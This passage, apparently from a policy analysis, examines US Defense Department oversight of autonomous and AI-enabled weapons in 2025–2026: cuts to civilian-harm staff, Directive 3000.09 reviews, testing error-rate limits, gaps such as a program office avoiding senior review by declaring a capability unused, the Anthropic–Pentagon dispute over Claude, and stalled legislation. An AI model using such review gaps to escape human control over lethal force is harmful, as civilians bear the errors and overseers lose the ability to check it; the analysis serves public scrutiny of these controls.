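Commanders rely on military lawyers to tell them what counts as a potential violation. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and asked for nominations to fill those posts and the Navy's. He said he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and don't act as roadblocks. Later that year the department agreed to lend up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. The directive still requires legal advisers, but lawyers who saw the dismissals may be slower to tell a commander that a strike needs reporting, and those hearing immigration cases can't advise units.

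The cuts to civilian-harm staff went deeper. Under a 2019 law that directed the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, the department had created teams that worked with commanders on target planning. The teams checked that targets were military, helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools, and suggested smaller weapons (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth cut these teams by 90 percent. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the department's main office for this work, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, according to a report that The Intercept (2026) obtained. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

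ProPublica linked the cuts to Hegseth's decision to make "lethality" a top priority. According to Newswav's summary, critics of the civilian-harm program said that the military already built the law of war into its planning and that extra review made it less effective in battle. Lawyers did already review plans, but the law-of-war process records potential violations, and an honest mistake by a targeting algorithm often isn't one. The civilian-harm staff and their database were the natural place to record such mistakes and spot patterns. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

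A group of lawmakers wrote that the cuts were "potentially in violation of federal law". The Pentagon told ProPublica that it would respond to the lawmakers directly. By November 2026, civilian protection had also become a focus of Palantir's message to Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A 30 November memo set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the President a nominee to lead it, and a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Congress must authorize a new combatant command. If Congress does not pass legislation, the memo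 would have the secretary delegate whatever authorities are available (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The new combatant command would have the same duties under Directive 2311.01 as the others, including reporting incidents to the Secretary. But its approved mission is mostly to build and sustain uncrewed systems, so the regional commands may do much of the fighting with them. If a munition it supplied hit a water truck in the Middle East, the report would normally go through Central Command. The new command, which is best placed to fix the munition, would learn of the error only if someone forwarded the report.

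## Are these processes enough for AI-enabled weapons?

Those who think these processes are enough start by pointing out that the law of war already applies to every strike, whatever software it uses. Critics object that testing can't supply the evidence the reviews need, that much military AI never reaches the senior review, that the standard of human judgment is too vague, and that the department polices itself. Most of these objections concern the directives or how officials carry them out, and only the one about vagueness leads many critics to call for new law.

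### The case that they suffice

The law of war binds people, and they keep their duties when they use an autonomous weapon. A commander who sends the loitering munition into a ten-kilometer square must take feasible precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm, just as they would before ordering a crew to fire a howitzer. A commander who doesn't know enough about the munition to make those judgments should not launch it.

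Every weapon also needs a legal review, and certain autonomous weapons need the senior review too. Lawfare described the senior review as extra scrutiny on top of the "regular bureaucratic hoops".

Autonomy might reduce civilian harm. A munition with a camera might recognize a school bus that drives up after the crew fires and break off the attack, which a howitzer shell can't do. Software also doesn't shoot out of fear or revenge. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09 gave a military reason for autonomy, writing that the war in Ukraine showed that jamming can disrupt remotely piloted weapons.

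Whether autonomous weapons reduce civilian deaths depends on what they replace. An autonomous munition could save many lives if it replaces unguided rockets, but could cause some additional deaths if it replaces a drone pilot with a clear view of the target. Cheap munitions might also lead commanders to attack targets they would once have left alone, so total deaths could rise even if each strike became more precise.

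The senior review has little public record to judge it by. In 2019, more than six years after the first version of Directive 3000.09, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. Either no program had the features that trigger the review, or officials had waived it.

### What testing can prove

A lawyer can judge the munition's reliability only from what testers have learned about it. Suppose they show its network 300 civilian vehicles, one at a time, and it never mistakes one for a launcher. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate were *p*, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 4.9 percent when *p* is 1 percent.

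A network that gets one vehicle in a hundred wrong would therefore have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. A perfect score rules out error rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. This limit is approximately three divided by the number of error-free trials.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Expected errors per 1,000 vehicles at that rate |
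|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The true error rate may be far below these limits, but even a 1 percent error rate adds up over a search. If the munition passes 50 civilian vehicles and has a 1 percent chance of misidentifying each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble wartime conditions. Three hundred vehicles filmed at one desert range in one week share the same light and dust, so they are weaker evidence than 300 filmed in different places. An enemy will look for disguises that the testers never tried.

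Retraining weakens the evidence further. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that even small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behavior in significant and often obscure ways. The 300 trials tested the old network. Much of its behavior will probably carry over to the new one, but nobody can say exactly how much, so the trials no longer support the 1 percent limit. If the contractor retrained the network every month, restoring the limit each time would take 3,600 error-free trials a year. Testers could run these trials easily by showing each new version the same recorded images, but a network can do well on those images and badly on new ones.

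Defenders of the current system can reply that the law requires feasible precautions rather than a tiny error rate, and that human crews make mistakes too. If trained soldiers misidentified 3 percent of the same vehicles, a network with an error rate below 1 percent would be an improvement, and refusing to field it could lead to more civilian deaths. This argument is good only if someone has tested the soldiers on the same images. The problem lies mostly in how the department carries out its reviews, though Directive 3000.09 contributes by setting no maximum error rate.

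Wood and Hamilton want the reviews to begin earlier. Forces have good reason to retrain a model on recent battlefield data, but testing the new version can take longer than building the next one. A review that begins only when a weapon is ready to field therefore falls behind the technology. If it finds a defect, engineers also have to redo every later version they have built on the defective one.

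Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, so that review runs alongside development. The advisers would give input at the company's discretion and would add no oversight. The proposal is meant to help with the legal review, the senior review and testing, since all three draw on the same evidence. For example, an adviser at the munition's maker might notice in the second month that every training picture of a launcher shows it on bare ground, and suggest adding pictures of launchers in snow and woods. Finding the problem then would be much cheaper than finding it just before fielding.

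The company could ignore the advice, though. An adviser who has spent two years improving the munition may also be reluctant to call it unready, so someone else should do the final review. Earlier advice also wouldn't reduce the number of trials, because each new version would still need its own. But the proposal at least tries to speed up reviews without weakening them. Wood and Hamilton are wary of simply removing rules, because many that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly.

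### AI outside the weapon

The senior review applies to weapons, but AI can affect who dies long before anyone fires one. A decision-support system that ranks targets for people doesn't need the review, even if they accept nearly everything it proposes. It may not need a weapons legal review either, if the department doesn't count it as a weapon. Tan pointed out that AI in the Iran war was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires.

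Tan expects this problem to grow. Autonomy may come to lie mainly in a network of systems, which would strain any policy that focuses on individual weapons. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans, tests and carries out multi-step actions, and it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify such a system. If one proposed 300 targets in an hour, an officer checking them alone would have 12 seconds for each. The weapons that hit those targets could all still count as semi-autonomous, because a person had selected every target.

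The definitions are also unclear for the weapons themselves. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which counts as a specific target group. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. Directive 3000.09 doesn't make clear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, a swarm that never had a senior review would do much the same thing as the munition that hunts for launchers.

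A weapon's category can also depend on how its owner chooses to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can recognize targets, track them, and coordinate attacks as a swarm. But in 2023 the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision to attack, so Tan considers the drones semi-autonomous in practice. Because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether any mode is meant to work autonomously, a program office could avoid the senior review by declaring that it doesn't intend to use a capability the weapon already has. Tan wants clearer limits on what counts as a specific target group and clearer categories for new uses of AI.

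The department can reply that the law of war and the reporting rules already apply to strikes in which software proposed the target. It could also reasonably object to requiring the senior review for all software that affects targeting, since top officials would end up approving map programs and weather forecasts. But that objection does not justify exempting programs that name or rank people and buildings to attack.

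The exemptions for defending bases and ships are easier to justify. A crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and the weapon is allowed to fire only at materiel. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group generally critical of Directive 3000.09, accepts that such an exception "may be legitimate".

The Pentagon could close most of these gaps in the directives by rewriting the definitions. But Human Rights Watch points out that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones, and the Pentagon can't fix that omission.

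### How much human judgment is "appropriate"?

Human Rights Watch objects that Directive 3000.09 leaves open what "appropriate" means and who decides. If one commander sent the munition to search a single valley for ten minutes and another sent it to search a whole province for a day, both could claim to have exercised appropriate judgment.

Even officers who work on such weapons have misunderstood the policy. CSIS cites Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, who said in 2021 that a human had to be in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement, though the policy contained no such rule. Pelini's mistake was on the cautious side, but another officer might think the policy allows more than it does.

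In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, which Tan cites, the US government defended this flexibility as deliberate, because the right level of human judgment depends on where a weapon operates. This argument has some merit, since a rule requiring a person to approve every target would be unworkable for a ship facing 20 missiles at once. In a crowded town, the same rule would protect few people if the operator had two seconds to decide.

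Lawyers have argued in public for decades about other vague terms in the law of war, such as "excessive" civilian harm and "feasible" precautions. But the decisions that would give "appropriate" a meaning are mostly secret, so a victim's family can't look up what earlier reviews accepted. Tan also doubts whether anyone could hold the brigade commander responsible if the scattered tanks led the swarm to break the law. The law binds people, but a court still has to identify a wrong decision that someone made.

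Some of the wording that Human Rights Watch dislikes is more defensible. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 called for procedures to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimize failures, while the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch is right that this is weaker, but it is also more realistic, since no number of trials can ensure that a neural network won't fail. The main problem is that the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

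Human Rights Watch would replace "appropriate" judgment with "meaningful human control", a term that Tan considers just as ambiguous. But it and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic also propose a clearer rule, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Under that rule, the Army could still send the munition to hunt launchers but not soldiers. This would avoid one of the hardest problems for software, telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle. It would also rule out a weapon that targeted people more accurately than soldiers do, if one could be built.

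The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organization that promotes the Geneva Conventions, also wants a binding treaty with both prohibitions and restrictions. Supporters of such a treaty believe better directives would not be enough because they consider the existing law inadequate. The United States has opposed negotiating new law and argued for voluntary commitments. The US proposal for a code of conduct in 2021 won little support, according to Human Rights Watch.

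New international limits now seem unlikely soon. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, met in Geneva for a review conference. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of binding rules. But decisions at the conference require consensus among 128 parties, and *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

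*UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian, says the parties will instead work by consensus on an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny had reported that both the United States and Russia were trying to block binding rules. A treaty written elsewhere by other countries would bind the United States only if it joined. For now, the department's directives remain the most specific limits on autonomy in US weapons.

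### Who checks the department?

DoD writes these directives, appoints the reviewers and can waive the senior review. An official who wants to field a weapon quickly may work for the same superiors as the official who decides whether it is ready.

Some self-policing is hard to avoid because weapons reviews involve secret data and technical knowledge that few outsiders have. There are some outside checks, but they work mostly after the fact. GAO has criticized the department's records of alleged violations, and the department must notify the defense committees of waivers. The firing of senior military lawyers in 2025 showed how much the internal checks depend on the people in charge. This weakness comes partly from the directives' design and partly from how the current leadership runs the system.

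A supplier can act as another check by refusing to let the military use its product in certain ways. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and other issues. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep limits that went beyond the law.

The argument for the Pentagon's side is that elected leaders and the law should decide how the country fights, because voters can't remove a company's chief executive. Commanders also need to know during a war that their software will remain available, and a force with several suppliers could have to follow different rules for each one. If the law and the directives are too permissive, Congress can change them.

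In Anthropic's favor, companies are normally free to decide what they sell and for which uses, and a developer may know more than its customer about how the model fails. No US law bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful purpose" could include putting a model in a weapon before the model is reliable enough. A defense secretary can also rewrite a directive without asking anyone outside the government, whereas changing a contract requires both parties to agree.

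Both sides have a point, but a supplier's limits are a poor substitute for public rules. They cover only that supplier's products, so the Pentagon can buy from someone else. They are also hard to enforce. Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. A contract that bans "fully autonomous weapons" would also face the definitional problems Tan describes, because the company and the Pentagon could both sign it and still disagree about whether it covered the scattered tanks.

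Congress could settle some of this by statute. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would write both the senior review and the standard of appropriate human judgment into law. As Liang reported, it would also require that operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The department would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI and autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

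The committee's text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee was not trying to slow it down. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill that the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The text also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced separate bills, and Gillibrand's would also ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.

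These proposals would make the rules harder for a secretary to cancel, but the Senate text keeps the word "appropriate". In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the efforts in Congress but found that important gaps in civilian protection remained.

The defense bill has stalled, mainly because of the Iran war. On 14 July, a motion to move the Senate version toward debate failed because it received 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). House leaders planned to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending it to the Senate.

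In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only a committee in the Senate. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits. If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters of the Senate provisions will have to reintroduce them.
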